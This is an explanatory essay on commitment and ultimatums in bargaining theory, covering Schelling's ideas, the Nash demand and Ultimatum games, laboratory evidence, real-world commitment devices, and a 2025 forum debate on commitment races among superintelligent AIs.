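# Committing in advance to an ultimatum: when it wins a bargain and when it fails

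## The bargaining problem and the party that cannot be moved

A bargaining problem arises when two parties can both gain by agreeing but want different agreements. For example, a union and an employer both lose from a strike, and there is usually a range of wages that both would prefer to one. Within that range, whatever one side gains, the other loses. One side can try to settle the matter with an ultimatum, which is a demand combined with a refusal to take anything less, so the other side must accept it or get nothing. Since the 1950s, economists and game theorists have studied when ultimatums work. In the extreme case, a party could not take less even if it wanted to, and in the simplest models that party gets nearly all the gains from agreement.

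In the usual toy example, two people, Ann and Ben, can have $10 if they agree how to divide it, and otherwise neither gets anything. Each cares only about their own dollars, and each knows this about the other. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Schelling (1956) distinguished two kinds of bargaining. In one, people look for arrangements that suit both of them better, as when an insurance firm pays a client cash instead of repairing the car. In the other, they divide what there is, so more for one means less for the other. The $10 example involves only the second kind.

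Suppose Ann announces that she will take no less than $5. Ben has no reason to believe her, because she would still rather take $4, or even one cent, than get nothing. Ann has no more reason to believe Ben if he makes a similar demand. Wherever they stop, at least one of them would have accepted less, and the other knows it. As Schelling put it, "There is no resting place." Each concedes if they expect the other to hold out, and holds out if they expect the other to concede, so what Ben expects of Ann depends on what he thinks she expects of him.

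By the same reasoning, Ann and Ben could hold to any split. If Ann is convinced that Ben will not go below $7, then $3 is the best she can get, and she takes it. If Ben is sure that she is convinced, he has no reason to go below $7. The same argument works for $5 or $9, so neither the money nor what Ann and Ben want determines the split.

People do strike bargains, though, and Schelling looked for the explanation in their tactics. The tactics that interested him all involve a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". A commitment is an act that removes or penalises one's own later options in this way.

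### Choosing without seeing: the Nash demand game and Chicken

Game theory describes such situations precisely. A game specifies the players, the strategies (complete plans of action) available to each, and what each player receives for every combination of strategies.

In the Nash demand game, named after the mathematician John Nash, Ann and Ben each write down how much of $10 they demand, without seeing what the other writes. If the demands are compatible, meaning they add up to no more than $10, each gets what he or she wrote. Otherwise both get nothing, which game theorists call an impasse. If Ann writes $6 and Ben writes $4, they get those amounts. If she writes $6 and he writes $5, they get nothing. If she writes $5 and he writes $4, both are paid but a dollar goes unclaimed.

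The standard way to predict what the two will write is to look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only his own. Ann writing $6 and Ben writing $4 is an equilibrium. Given that Ben writes $4, Ann would get less by writing $5 and nothing by writing $7, so she has no reason to change. Given that Ann writes $6, Ben has no reason to change either. Ann writing $5 and Ben writing $4 is not an equilibrium, because Ben could have gained a dollar by writing $5.

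Many pairs of demands pass this test. If Ann and Ben must write whole dollars, all eleven pairs that add up to exactly $10 pass, from $0 and $10 to $10 and $0. A twelfth pair, in which both write $10 and get nothing, also passes because neither can do better by changing only their own demand. The circularity in Schelling's argument thus reappears as several possible outcomes, with nothing in the test to choose between them.

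Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, a survey of Schelling's influence on game theory, explains that players could not all believe a prediction that is not an equilibrium, because at least one of them would then want to do something else. This argument settles what rational players will do when a game has a single equilibrium, but when there are several, it only rules out the other outcomes and doesn't show which equilibrium to expect. Schelling's answer was the focal point, which is anything in the surroundings or history of a game that draws both players' attention to one equilibrium. This can lead them to expect that equilibrium, and once they expect it, they have reason to play it. An even split of $10 is the obvious candidate because people notice it and are used to it, although the payoffs give them no more reason to choose it than a split of $6 and $4.

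Chicken is a cruder game, with no room for compromise. Two drivers head straight for each other, and each wants the other to swerve, but if neither does, they crash. In Schelling's own version, two trucks loaded with dynamite meet on a road wide enough for one, and one must back up to let the other through.

Myerson analyses a game with nearly the same structure. Two people stand near a valuable asset, and each must decide, without seeing the other's decision, whether to claim it or to defer. A lone claimant gets the asset. Two claimants fight, and each bears a cost. With a value of 99 and a cost of 1, the payoffs (Ann's first, Ben's second) are these:

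| | Ben claims | Ben defers |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann claims** | −1, −1 | 99, 0 |
| **Ann defers** | 0, 99 | 0, 0 |

In two equilibria, one player claims the asset and the other defers, and these differ only in who gets the asset. Myerson reads them as a small model of ownership. If everyone expects Ann to claim and Ben to defer, the asset is in effect Ann's, and Ben would only hurt himself by disputing it.

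In a third equilibrium, both choose at random. Each claims with a probability equal to the value divided by the sum of value and cost, here 99 per cent, which leaves the other indifferent between claiming and deferring. They then fight about 98 times in a hundred, and each earns zero on average. If the cost of a fight rises to 9,900, which is closer to the dynamite case, each claims about one time in a hundred and still earns zero on average.

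When the other person is certain to insist on their claim, the best reply for someone in Ben's place is always to defer. This is why a driver in Chicken wants to convince the other driver that he won't swerve.

### Choosing in turn: the Ultimatum Game

In both of those games, the players choose without seeing each other's choice. In the Ultimatum Game, Ann, the proposer, first offers a split of the $10. Ben, the responder, sees the offer and either accepts it, in which case both get what she proposed, or refuses it, in which case both get nothing. Ben cannot make a counter-offer.

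Ben's strategy in this game is a rule that covers every offer he might receive. Suppose his rule is to refuse anything under $9, and Ann offers him $9. This is a Nash equilibrium because Ann, who keeps $1, would get nothing if she offered less, and no other rule would get Ben more from the offer she makes. But the equilibrium holds only because Ann never tests Ben's threat to refuse a lower offer. If she offered him $1 and he cared only about money, he would rather take it than carry out the threat.

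Subgame-perfect equilibrium is a stricter concept that removes such cases. It is a Nash equilibrium whose threats would be worth carrying out at every later point of the game, including points that the players never reach. The way to find one is to work backwards from the end of the game. Ben does better to accept any offer above zero than to reject it. Ann can work this out, so she offers $1 and keeps $9. If Ben would also accept when he has nothing to gain or lose, she may instead offer nothing and keep all $10. Ben's threat to hold out for $9 was not credible, meaning that Ann had no reason to believe he would carry it out.

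Real people do not play like this in the laboratory, where proposers offer on average something like 30 to 40 per cent of the money and responders often refuse less than about a fifth. The $9 and $1 result describes players who care only about their own payoff and know this of each other. It is still a useful baseline because it isolates the effect of the order of moves. In the demand game, with the same players and the same money, any split could be an equilibrium. Changing only the timing, so that Ben knows Ann's offer when he chooses, gives Ann nearly everything.

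Game theorists were slow to take this in. John von Neumann, one of the field's founders, had argued that any game played out over time could be reduced to one in which the players choose complete plans simultaneously. Myerson notes that this reduction tends to hide questions of information and timing, and he gives Schelling much of the credit for bringing them back. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who did much to develop the later theory, wrote that Schelling was the first to point out how much depends on whether a player can make firm commitments.

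### A rock in Ben's chair

In the Ultimatum Game, Ben wants Ann to believe that he will refuse $1. His problem is that he can reconsider once she offers it, and Ann knows he will then have every reason to accept.

If a rock with "$9 or nothing" written on it takes Ben's place, Ann can leave $9 with the rock and keep $1, or leave with nothing. The rock cannot reconsider later, so the objection to Ben's threat does not apply. Even if Ann finds the terms outrageous and has excellent arguments for an even split, she will take the $1 if she cares only about money. She is still the proposer, but she gets $8 less than she did when she faced Ben.

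The other games have the same result. If Ann can read "$9" on the other slip before she writes her own demand, her best reply is $1. A truck driver who meets a boulder on a one-lane road has to back up, because the boulder cannot move.

A rock with an ultimatum stands for a person, institution or machine whose demand cannot change whatever the other side says or does, either because it was built that way or because it has made itself so. To win the bargain, such a party must also make its commitment visible in time, meaning that the other side knows of it before binding itself. If the writing on the rock faces the wall, Ann may well ask for $5, and then nobody gets anything. That would matter a great deal to someone who had made himself immovable in the hope of getting $9.

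### The argument of April 2025

The phrase "rock with an ultimatum" appears in a discussion on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning, decision theory and artificial intelligence. The discussion began with Knight Lee's post of 12 April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. In a commitment race, each side gains by binding itself before the other does. If both rush to do so, they may end up with incompatible demands that neither can withdraw. *The Commitment Races problem*, an August 2019 post by Daniel Kokotajlo, set out this worry, which Lee was answering.

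Unlike Ann and Ben, Lee's bargainers are superintelligent systems too far apart to exchange messages, and each works out what the other would do by simulating it. Deals between such parties are called acausal trade. *Acausal Trade* defines this as a deal in which each agent benefits by predicting what the other wants and doing it, though the two may be unable to communicate or affect each other and may lack direct evidence that the other exists. In this setting, looking at the other side's demand means simulating the other side closely enough to learn it. Much the same logic applies to people bargaining face to face.

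The rock comes up most explicitly in the comments. One commenter objected that a player who receives a stingy offer can still refuse it, at a cost to himself, and so deter people from making such offers. Lee agreed, but expected those who think commitment races are a serious danger to reply that nobody would bother to punish a rock, so an opponent who can make himself rock-like still wins, and players would again race to commit. Lee answered that reply in the following numbered steps.

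1. A rock with an ultimatum wins if the other side knows what it is before choosing its own demand.
2. No intelligent agent with real power can turn itself into a rock so convincingly that others know it for one in time.
3. The other side can also refuse to look until it has fixed its own demand, which Lee calls self-blindfolding.
4. Each side must therefore choose its ultimatum without knowing the other's.
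5. Each side should therefore choose an ultimatum that is compatible with the ones others are likely to choose, such as a demand for half the pie.

The first step concedes the result in the idealised games. The second and third are factual claims about what a would-be rock and its opponent can do, and either might be true without the other. If step 4 follows from them, the parties are playing the Nash demand game, where each commits to a demand before seeing the other's, rather than the Ultimatum Game, where the second player sees the first player's offer before responding.

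This is a real gain for anyone who fears rocks, because a demand for $9 that nobody has seen frightens nobody. It does not by itself deliver the even split. The blind game has eleven equilibria that use up the whole pie, and $9 and $1 is one of them, so step 5 also needs some reason to think that both sides will settle on the middle. (For demands that overlap slightly, the post adds a scheme of graduated punishment, meant to keep a small misjudgement from destroying the whole pie.)

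In a note of 13 April, Lee gave the solution a 75 per cent chance of working. By 16 April Lee had added another note reporting a potentially fatal flaw. The argument gave a bargainer no reason not to make an exception and yield to certain rocks.

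## Why a commitment that is seen first takes the larger share

Lee begins by conceding that a rock with an ultimatum wins if the other side knows it is facing one before choosing its own demand. The proof is short, but its assumptions matter more because a real opponent may not satisfy all of them.

### Solving the game backwards

Ann and Ben again have $10 to divide in the Nash demand game, but this time Ann writes her demand first and cannot change it. Ben reads it before writing his own. Poulsen (2007), in *Learning to Make Strategic Moves*, solved this version of the game and ran it in a laboratory.

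Ben moves last, so the solution starts with his choice. Suppose Ann has written $6. If Ben writes $4, he gets $4. If he writes less, he gets less, and if he writes more, he gets nothing. For any demand Ann makes below $10, Ben does best to write exactly what is left. If X is the whole sum and a is Ann's demand, his best reply is X − a.

Ann can work this out, so she knows that she will receive any amount she writes below $10. If amounts must be in whole dollars, she has no reason to write less than $9. If she writes $10, Ben gets nothing whatever he writes, so her best choice depends on how he would respond. If he would write $0, she should write $10 and get all of it. If he would write anything more, writing $10 would get her nothing, so she should write $9.

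Leaving aside strategies with random choices, the game therefore has two subgame-perfect equilibria. Ann takes everything in one and all but the smallest unit of money in the other. Ben gets at most a cent if they can divide the money to the cent.

The even split was an equilibrium when the two wrote without seeing each other's numbers, but it is not subgame-perfect here, because Ben would have to write $5 even after reading $9 and give up the dollar he could get by writing $1. That threat is no more credible than his threat to hold out for $9 in the Ultimatum Game.

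Ann wins here because she commits first, which is not always the same as speaking first. In the Ultimatum Game, the rock in Ben's chair won even though Ann made the opening offer, because its demand was already fixed.

### Why the cause of Ann's firmness makes no difference

Ben's best reply depends on the figure Ann wrote and on her inability to change it, not on why she can't. She might be acting under orders, she might have bet her savings on getting $9, or a rock marked $9 might have taken her place. In every case, Ben gets $1 if he writes $1 and nothing if he writes more. He may despise a greedy Ann and feel nothing about a rock, but if he cares only about his dollars in this one game, he writes $1 against either.

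Schelling explained this with a legal doctrine called the "last clear chance". Before an accident, there is a moment after which nobody can prevent it, and one party may lose the power to prevent it before the other does. Schelling described a commitment as a way of leaving the last clear chance with the other party, who must fully understand that he has it. If one driver speeds up until he can no longer stop, and the other driver realises this, the other driver has to give way. The same would be true if the first driver's brakes had failed.

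Schelling found the same manoeuvre in government. When Congress attaches a rider to a bill at the end of a session, the President has the last chance to save the bill but must accept the rider to do so. An agency may spend its annual budget so early in the year that the legislature has little choice but to provide more. Arthur Smithies, who wrote on the American budget process, called this "coercive deficiency". The legislature faces the same shortfall whether the agency's officials planned it or were careless.

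### The house and the bet

The rules of the game stop Ann from changing her demand. Most bargainers have no such rule and have to find their own way to bind themselves. In Schelling's example, a man wants to buy a house that is worth $20,000 to him, and wants the seller to believe that he will pay no more than $16,000.

He could say so, but the seller would have no reason to believe him. Schelling's advice was to make it true, because a true claim is easier to prove than a false one. If the buyer likes the house because it is near his business, he could move the business far enough away that the house really is worth only $16,000 to him. That ought to convince the seller, but the buyer would gain nothing, since he would then pay $16,000 for a house worth $16,000 to him.

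A legally enforceable bet with a third party works better. The buyer agrees to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house, which is worth $20,000 to him. At $16,000, he owes no forfeit and comes out $4,000 ahead. At $16,001, he would pay $21,001 in all and lose $1,001, so he is better off walking away. At any higher price, he would lose even more. A seller who knows about the bet can have $16,000 or no sale. If the seller would rather take $16,000 than keep the house, the buyer gets it at that price and never pays the forfeit.

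The size of the forfeit matters. At any price above the limit, the buyer's gain is $20,000 minus the price minus the forfeit. To hold him to $16,000, the forfeit has to wipe out his gain at every higher price, however slightly higher. The least that will do this is $4,000, which is the difference between what the house is worth to him and the limit he wants to hold. Here is what he gains or loses at various prices, where walking away would leave him with zero:

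| Price | No bet | $2,000 forfeit | $4,000 forfeit | $5,000 forfeit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $16,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| $17,000 | $3,000 | $1,000 | −$1,000 | −$2,000 |
| $18,000 | $2,000 | $0 | −$2,000 | −$3,000 |
| $19,000 | $1,000 | −$1,000 | −$3,000 | −$4,000 |

With a forfeit of only $2,000, the buyer would still be willing to pay any price below $18,000. He would gain a little even at $17,999, and a seller who knew his position could hold out for that. The small bet may even leave him worse off. At a price of $17,000, he would keep $1,000 instead of $3,000, because the forfeit would go to the third party.

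Schelling's $5,000 forfeit is $1,000 more than the buyer needs, which gives him some protection if the seller suspects that he values the house at more than he claims. Even if the house were worth $21,000 to him, he would gain nothing by paying more than $16,000. A lower price limit requires a larger forfeit, so to hold himself to $13,000, the buyer would have to risk $7,000.

Nobody has physically prevented the buyer from paying $17,000. He has only made it a bad idea, but for the seller's purposes that comes to the same thing as facing a rock, at least while the bet stands. (The seller might offer the third party a modest sum to cancel it, as Schelling himself pointed out.)

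### Which kinds of weakness help

The buyer got a better price by making one of his own options worse. Schelling (1993), in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, recalled that he thought of this idea in graduate school while reading reviews of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, the founding text of game theory, but not the book. He expressed it as the paradox that in bargaining "weakness is often strength".

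Schelling gives the example of a man who knocks at a door and says that he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10. He is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot, because they suggest that he may carry out the threat. The householder would expect a calm, well-dressed man to think better of it. Schelling also observed that a government too weak to collect taxes may receive foreign aid that donors would deny a government in control of its own resources.

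In the backward solution, a weakness helps a bargainer only if it leaves him unable to back down, as seems to be the case for the man on the porch. A house seller who must have cash by Friday is likely to get a lower price because he can't refuse a bad offer. Ann would likewise be easier to exploit if she could not leave without at least some money and Ben knew it.

Schelling imagined a culture in which everyone knows which people regard the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. When a believer says "$16,000, cross my heart", that is his final offer. When an unbeliever asks for $19,000, everybody knows he is only bargaining. The believer has fewer options than the unbeliever and gets the better price, even if he is no cleverer or richer.

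### What the proof assumes

For Ann to get $9 or more by committing to it, five conditions have to hold.

1. Her commitment is irrevocable. If she can tear up her slip and write another, Ben can insist on $5 and wait for her to come down.
2. Ben sees it before he binds himself. If he doesn't know about the $9, he may write $5 in good faith, and then both get nothing.
3. Ann is first. If Ben has already bound himself to $5, her demand for $9 produces an impasse. Even where "cross my heart" binds everyone, the buyer cannot win with $16,000 if the seller has already shouted "$19,000, cross my heart".
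4. Her demand is within what Ben can concede. If Ben would have to give up a $2 job elsewhere to make the deal, he will turn down $1, however firm she is. In the same way, the buyer's bet would destroy the sale if the seller could not let the house go for less than $17,000.
5. Ben prefers a little to nothing.

Schelling knew that these conditions often fail. In the real negotiations he had in mind, such as wage and tariff talks, a commitment is hard to establish, and neither side can be quite sure how strong it is. Both sides may be able to commit, though seldom equally well, and either may take a position that the other cannot accept. He recognized that the fifth condition could fail even in the house example, since an enraged seller might withhold the house "in sheer spite".

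The first four conditions are easy to meet in a laboratory. A computer can lock in Ann's demand and show it to Ben before he chooses, and the experimenter can ensure that neither has anything to gain elsewhere. The remaining question is whether Ben will accept the small share Ann leaves him.

### What people do when little is left for them

Poulsen tested this at the University of Copenhagen in 2006. In one treatment, 74 participants played the demand game in turn, with 100 points (about $3.60) to divide. Half always demanded first and half always second, with new random pairings in each of 15 rounds. The theory predicts that the first player will demand 99 or 100 points.

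The first players demanded 60.2 points on average and earned 48.9, while the second players earned 34.6. In 464 of the 555 pairings, the demands were compatible. In the other 91, about one in six, the second player saw how much was left and asked for more than that, so both got nothing. Given how second players actually responded, a demand of 60 earned first players the most.

Moving first was therefore worth about 14 points a round, far less than in the proof. Confusion probably doesn't explain all the refusals, because players had to answer test questions on the rules correctly before they could start. But two features of the experiment may have encouraged refusals. Refusing a share of 10 points cost a player only 36 cents. Also, with 74 people spread over four sessions, players must have met some partners more than once in 15 rounds, even if they couldn't recognise them. Second players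 may therefore have refused a large demand in the hope that the next one would be smaller.

Evidence from the Ultimatum Game goes back to an experiment that Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze published in 1982. Falk's lecture slides, *Experimental and behavioral economics*, summarise the results. In 21 pairings, proposers offered 37 per cent of the money on average, and seven offered half. When experienced players played again a week later, the average offer fell to 32 per cent and only two proposers offered half. These offers were closer to the theoretical prediction, but responders refused five of the 21.

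A larger set of decisions shows what greed costs a proposer. Calvillo and Burgeno (2015), in *Cognitive reflection predicts the acceptance of unfair ultimatum game offers*, showed 306 students at a Californian university 20 offers each, four at every whole-dollar amount from $1 to $5 out of a $10 pot. The same acceptance rates appear, credited only to "one paper", in Arbital's *Ultimatum Game*, a wiki article that discusses how a rational responder should behave. Multiplying each rate by what the proposer would keep gives his average earnings:

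| Offer | Responders who accept | Proposer keeps if accepted | Proposer's average earnings | Acceptance needed to earn $4.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 96% | $5 | $4.80 | 96% |
| $4 | 79% | $6 | $4.74 | 80% |
| $3 | 45% | $7 | $3.15 | 69% |
| $2 | 27% | $8 | $2.16 | 60% |
| $1 | 20% | $9 | $1.80 | 53% |

The $1 offer is the worst in the table for the proposer, although it should win nearly everything against a purely self-interested responder. Only 20 per cent of responders accepted it, and 53 per cent would have had to accept for the proposer to do as well as with an even split. Offers of $5 and $4 are effectively tied, because the six-cent gap is well within the sampling error.

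*Cognitive Control and Individual Differences in Economic Ultimatum Decision-Making* (De Neys, Novitskiy, Geeraerts and colleagues, 2011) reports much the same pattern. Among some 400 people, acceptance fell from 98 per cent for even splits to 45 per cent when the proposer wanted to keep seven-tenths, 17 per cent for eight-tenths and 11 per cent for nine-tenths. A proposer who demanded $9 out of $10 from these people would earn 99 cents on average.

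The exact rates are uncertain. In an earlier study with students from the same university, Calvillo and Burgeno showed each of 184 participants a single offer of $2 out of $10, and 54.3 per cent accepted it, twice the rate in the table. At that rate, a proposer who keeps $8 earns $4.34 on average. An even split would still earn him more if nearly everyone accepted it, but by less than a dollar. In both studies, the experimenters paid only a random subset of participants, so many may have treated the money as hypothetical, and people refuse hypothetical offers more often than real ones. More than 80 per cent of the participants were women, and all of those who gave their age were 43 or younger.

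Calvillo and Burgeno tested whether people refuse offers because they haven't thought the decision through, using puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Students who did better on such puzzles accepted more offers, but the scores explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in what people did. The better scorers also accepted more offers of every size, including fair ones, which suggests that some of the others had misunderstood the game. These results don't make it likely that a little more reflection would lead most responders to act like Ben in the proof.

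The backward solution still works if Ben would rather have nothing than be treated badly. If he refuses anything under $3 and Ann knows it, she demands $7 and gets it. If she knows only how responders in general behave, she chooses the demand with the highest average payoff, as in the last table. She still gains from committing first if most people will accept somewhat less than half, as they did in Copenhagen, but she would gain little or nothing against the 306 Californian students.

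The responders were all dealing with a person, or what they believed was a person, who could have offered more. Arbital notes that people accept $2 out of $10 much more often when they know that the experimenter has barred the proposer from offering more. A rock cannot offer more either, so the figures may well underestimate how much people would let a real rock take.

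## How people and institutions bind themselves, and how the bindings fail

Outside the laboratory, a bargainer needs some person, rule or circumstance to hold him to his demand, and whoever holds him to it can often release him from it. Schelling thought it remarkable that neither people nor nations have a simple, universal way to commit themselves. They have many methods that sometimes work, and he explained how an opponent can respond to most of them.

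The firmest commitments are those that nobody present can reverse. A bank manager cannot open a vault with a time lock before the set hour, even if a robber threatens him. Schelling also mentions trucks with signs saying that the driver had no control over the alarm and locks, and police officers who carried numbered tickets that they could not erase. Once an officer had written down the licence number, the driver had nothing to gain by threatening him. At Yale, where Schelling taught, a rule stopped instructors from changing a grade after they had recorded it. Each of these devices protects people from pressure, but only in the narrow situation it was designed for. A house buyer who wants to hold himself to $16,000 has no similar device available.

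### Who can release the bargainer

The house buyer's commitment is his $5,000 bet with a third party, who can cancel it. The seller can therefore offer the third party, say, $100 to cancel the bet, and add that otherwise she will sell at $16,000. The buyer owes no forfeit at that price, so the third party must choose between $100 and nothing. If he takes the money, the seller knows that the buyer is again willing to pay up to $20,000.

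Schelling traced this weakness to the difference between a transfer cost and a real cost. The forfeit would move $5,000 from one person to another, so the three of them together lose nothing by cancelling the bet. A real cost is one that nobody receives. If the third party lives so far away that reaching him would cost the seller $3,000, the bet will hold against any seller who expects to gain less than that from cancelling it. The buyer could also bet with so many people that reaching them all would cost more than it was worth. Schelling imagined firms specialising in holding such contracts. A firm whose business depended on its reputation for never renegotiating would have more to lose from one release than a single seller was likely to offer.

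Instead of a bet, the buyer can use an agent. Suppose a board authorises its agent to pay at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months. The agent may think $17,000 is a fair price, but he has no power to pay it. This works only while he cannot get new instructions, so Schelling suggested placing the messenger too far from the principal for a reply to arrive before time ran out. The limit puts less pressure on a seller who can wait for the next board meeting.

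Some agents are useful because they have their own reasons not to give in. A motorist who threatens to sue over a dented car may well change his mind, but an insurance company has other accidents to settle and a reputation to protect, so the other driver is more likely to believe its threat. An agent's incentives can also work against his principal. Schelling noted that employees who conduct a negotiation sometimes earn more by reaching an agreement than by getting good terms. Such an employee is a poor choice when the principal needs someone who will hold firm.

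A legislature can give governments the same kind of help. If American officials are free to make the best tariff deal they can, their foreign partners may expect them to give way rather than go home with nothing. But if Congress has fixed the American position by law and will not reconvene in time to change it, the officials cannot give way, and their partners can see that. As with the board of directors, the commitment holds only while Congress cannot meet to change it.

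Union leaders can bind themselves by raising their members' expectations, which is riskier than a bet. In Schelling's example, the leaders intend to insist on a wage of $2 and expect the employer to offer $1.60. Before the talks, they tell the members that the employer can afford $2, and perhaps that any negotiator who comes back with much less is incompetent. If they then settle for $1.80, they may lose control of the members or lose their own jobs. The employer can't easily pay thousands of angry members to release the leaders from this commitment, so it is stronger than the bet. It is also harder to withdraw, so if the leaders have misjudged what the employer can pay, they will have caused a strike they can't call off.

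### Reputations and excuses

A bargainer with no agent and no angry members may still stake his reputation, by announcing his demand so publicly that accepting less would embarrass him or weaken him in later negotiations. A union that deals with many plants can point out that other employers would hear of any concession, but an employer with one plant and one union cannot make the same argument.

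A negotiator can bind himself by staking his reputation on a demand only if people know both what he demanded and what he finally accepted, because a retreat that nobody can observe does not harm his reputation. An opponent with no public of his own may therefore try to move the talks into private. If both sides have publics and both fear getting stuck, they may agree on secrecy beforehand.

Even a negotiator who has made a public commitment can sometimes retreat without appearing to. If union leaders have sworn to get $2 an hour, the employer can offer a lower wage plus fringe benefits that nobody can convert into an hourly rate. The leaders can then say that they got what they asked for. This makes it easier to settle at the end of a negotiation, but it weakens the commitment at the start, because an employer who foresees it has less reason to believe the union will hold out for $2.

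Schelling thought that commitments usually needed a principle behind them. It is hard for a union to look immovable about a wage of $2.07½ when $2.02¼ would do nearly as well. If it demands wages tied to the cost of living and calculates $2.07½ from that, it can argue that any lower figure would discredit the principle. But principles need interpreting, and an employer may be able to show that "productivity" has several meanings, or that the union has misapplied its own rule and is not committed to $2.07½ at all. Schelling called this casuistry and recommended it for helping an opponent as well as for trapping him. Someone ready to concede needs an explanation of why this isn't a concession, and it is in the other side's interest to supply one and not to gloat.

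Such help matters most after a commitment has failed. If two sides have bound themselves to incompatible demands, both would like to get free, but they can still fail because they disagree about how. If either the union or the employer backs out, the other gets the figure it demanded.

A public promise may do little to bind a government, as Greece's negotiations in 2015 show. On 15 May, according to Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, the prime minister, Alexis Tsipras, assured Greeks that his government would not back down on pensions and labour rules. On 13 July, he signed a preliminary agreement for an €86 billion rescue that crossed almost all of his "red lines" and included pension cuts and a freer labour market. Most observers had not expected him to hold out. Tatur supposes that the red lines were meant to influence where the later haggling would begin. They may have done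 so, since nobody knows what terms Greece would have got without them, but they did not stop Tsipras from conceding.

Tatur also lists reasons why weak commitments fail. The people whose good opinion a bargainer risks by backing down may never hear that he did, or may accept his excuse. A bargainer who dislikes breaking his word may find, when the moment comes, that he doesn't mind very much. A court may find a valid reason to release him from a contract meant to bind him.

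### Backing down at a price

Most of the bindings described so far penalize retreat but still allow it. The economist Abhinay Muthoo called such commitments partial, and his textbook chapter *Commitment Tactics* (1999) describes them as revocable, but possibly with a penalty. In his 1996 model, two players each demanded a share of a pie, and a player who accepted less than he had demanded incurred a penalty that grew with the shortfall. The more steeply a player's penalty rose, the larger his share in equilibrium.

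Muthoo assumed that players who made incompatible demands would settle by the Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula that picks the division with the largest product of the two players' gains. He did not model how they would behave after making those demands. Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, replaced the formula with a second decision for each player.

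Take a pie of size 1, and call the two demands z1 and z2. The excess is d = z1 + z2 − 1. If d is positive, the demands are incompatible and the players enter a concession stage, in which each either sticks to his demand or accepts what the other's demand leaves him, without knowing what the other is choosing. If both stick, both get nothing. A player who accepts while the other sticks gets 1 minus the other's demand and pays a cost of k times d, where k is how much each unit of retreat hurts him. (If both accept, they meet halfway and each pays for a smaller retreat.)

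A player who expects the other to stick will therefore concede only if 1 minus the other's demand is greater than k times d. Suppose both have demanded 0.6. The excess is 0.2 and conceding would bring 0.4, so a player concedes if k is below 2 and prefers an impasse if k is above 2. If Ann and Ben have each asked for $6 of their $10 and Ben's k is 1, conceding would bring him $4 and embarrassment equivalent to $2, so he concedes. If his k is 3, the embarrassment would be equivalent to $6, so he sticks.

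It might seem that Ann could make a concession more likely by demanding more and leaving herself further to fall. For Ben, though, each extra dollar in her demand takes a dollar from what he can get by conceding and adds a dollar to the distance he must climb down. If he has asked for $6, the figures are these:

| Ann demands | Left for Ben | Ben's retreat from $6 | Ben concedes if his k is below |
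|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $5 | $1 | 5 |
| $6 | $4 | $2 | 2 |
| $7 | $3 | $3 | 1 |
| $8 | $2 | $4 | 0.5 |
| $9 | $1 | $5 | 0.2 |

With a k of 1.5, Ben gives in to a demand for $6 but holds out against a demand for $7, so Ann commits him to refusing when she asks for too much.

Ben can exploit this. Suppose both have a k of 1 and Ben expects Ann to demand $8. He could ask for the remaining $2, but he does better to ask for $5. The demands then exceed the pie by $3. If Ben conceded, he would get $2 at a cost of $3, so he will certainly stick to his demand. If Ann conceded, she would get $5 at the same cost and come out $2 ahead, so she gives way. Ben gets his $5, and Ann would have been better off with a more modest demand.

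Dutta worked out which divisions survive this kind of counter-attack. With kA for Ann's cost and kB for Ben's, Ben's share divided by Ann's has to lie between kB/(1 + kA) and (1 + kB)/kA. Any division of the whole pie within those limits is an equilibrium. For the $10, his formula gives Ann the following:

| Ann's k | Ben's k | Ann's possible share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $3.33 to $6.67 |
| 4 | 1 | $6.67 to $8.33 |
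| 99 | 1 | $9.80 to $9.90 |
| 10 | 10 | $4.76 to $5.24 |
| 20 | 10 | $6.45 to $6.77 |

When Ann's k is 99 and Ben's is 1, she is almost fully committed to her demand and he is not, and she gets nearly everything. Neither needs to see the other's demand in advance for this to happen. Ben only needs to know how much retreating would hurt her. When retreating would hurt both of them badly, the split depends on how their k's compare. Players with equal k's split nearly evenly, and a player whose k is twice the other's gets about two-thirds.

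### When talks can start again

An impasse in this model is final, but most real negotiators can come back the next day. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) allows for this. If both players stick to their demands, they make new ones in another round. Because they are impatient, money agreed on later is worth less to them.

A player in this version incurs a penalty for backing down within a round but can open the next round with a lower demand without penalty. This is a strong assumption, since a union leader who asks for $2 in May and $1.70 in June may have to explain the change. Dutta defends it by arguing that the public notices an open concession more readily than a quiet change of position. His example is the negotiations between Canada and the United States from 1985 to 1988 over the waters of the Canadian Arctic. Canada's public claim to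 sovereignty at first left its negotiators little room for compromise. In a later round, they avoided the question of sovereignty, which amounted to a concession, and did not face the same constraint.

This game has many equilibria, some with long delays. Dutta narrows the outcomes by considering bargainers who know each other well and will not follow a course of play when they can see another in the same game that is better for both. These bargainers agree at once. As the penalties both would suffer for backing down grow in a fixed ratio, the range of possible agreements shrinks to a single one.

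That agreement is the Kalai bargaining solution, which the game theorist Ehud Kalai described in 1977. It fixes a ratio between the two players' gains and gives both as much as that ratio allows. Kalai didn't specify the ratio, but Dutta's model does. If Ann and Ben are equally patient and find concessions equally costly, they gain equally. If Ann's concession cost is twice Ben's, she gains twice as much. Greater patience has the same effect. If a dollar next round is worth 95 cents today to Ann and 90 cents to Ben, waiting costs her half as much as it costs him, so she again gains twice as much.

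Giving players equal gains can require giving them unequal shares. In an example Dutta borrows from Kalai, two equally patient and equally stubborn players divide 100 chips. If both can cash a chip for a dollar, they take 50 each. If the first player can cash his chips for three dollars each while the second still gets one, the first takes 25 and the second takes 75, so each gets $75. The Nash bargaining solution would split the chips evenly in both cases, which in the second case would give the first player $150 and the second $50.

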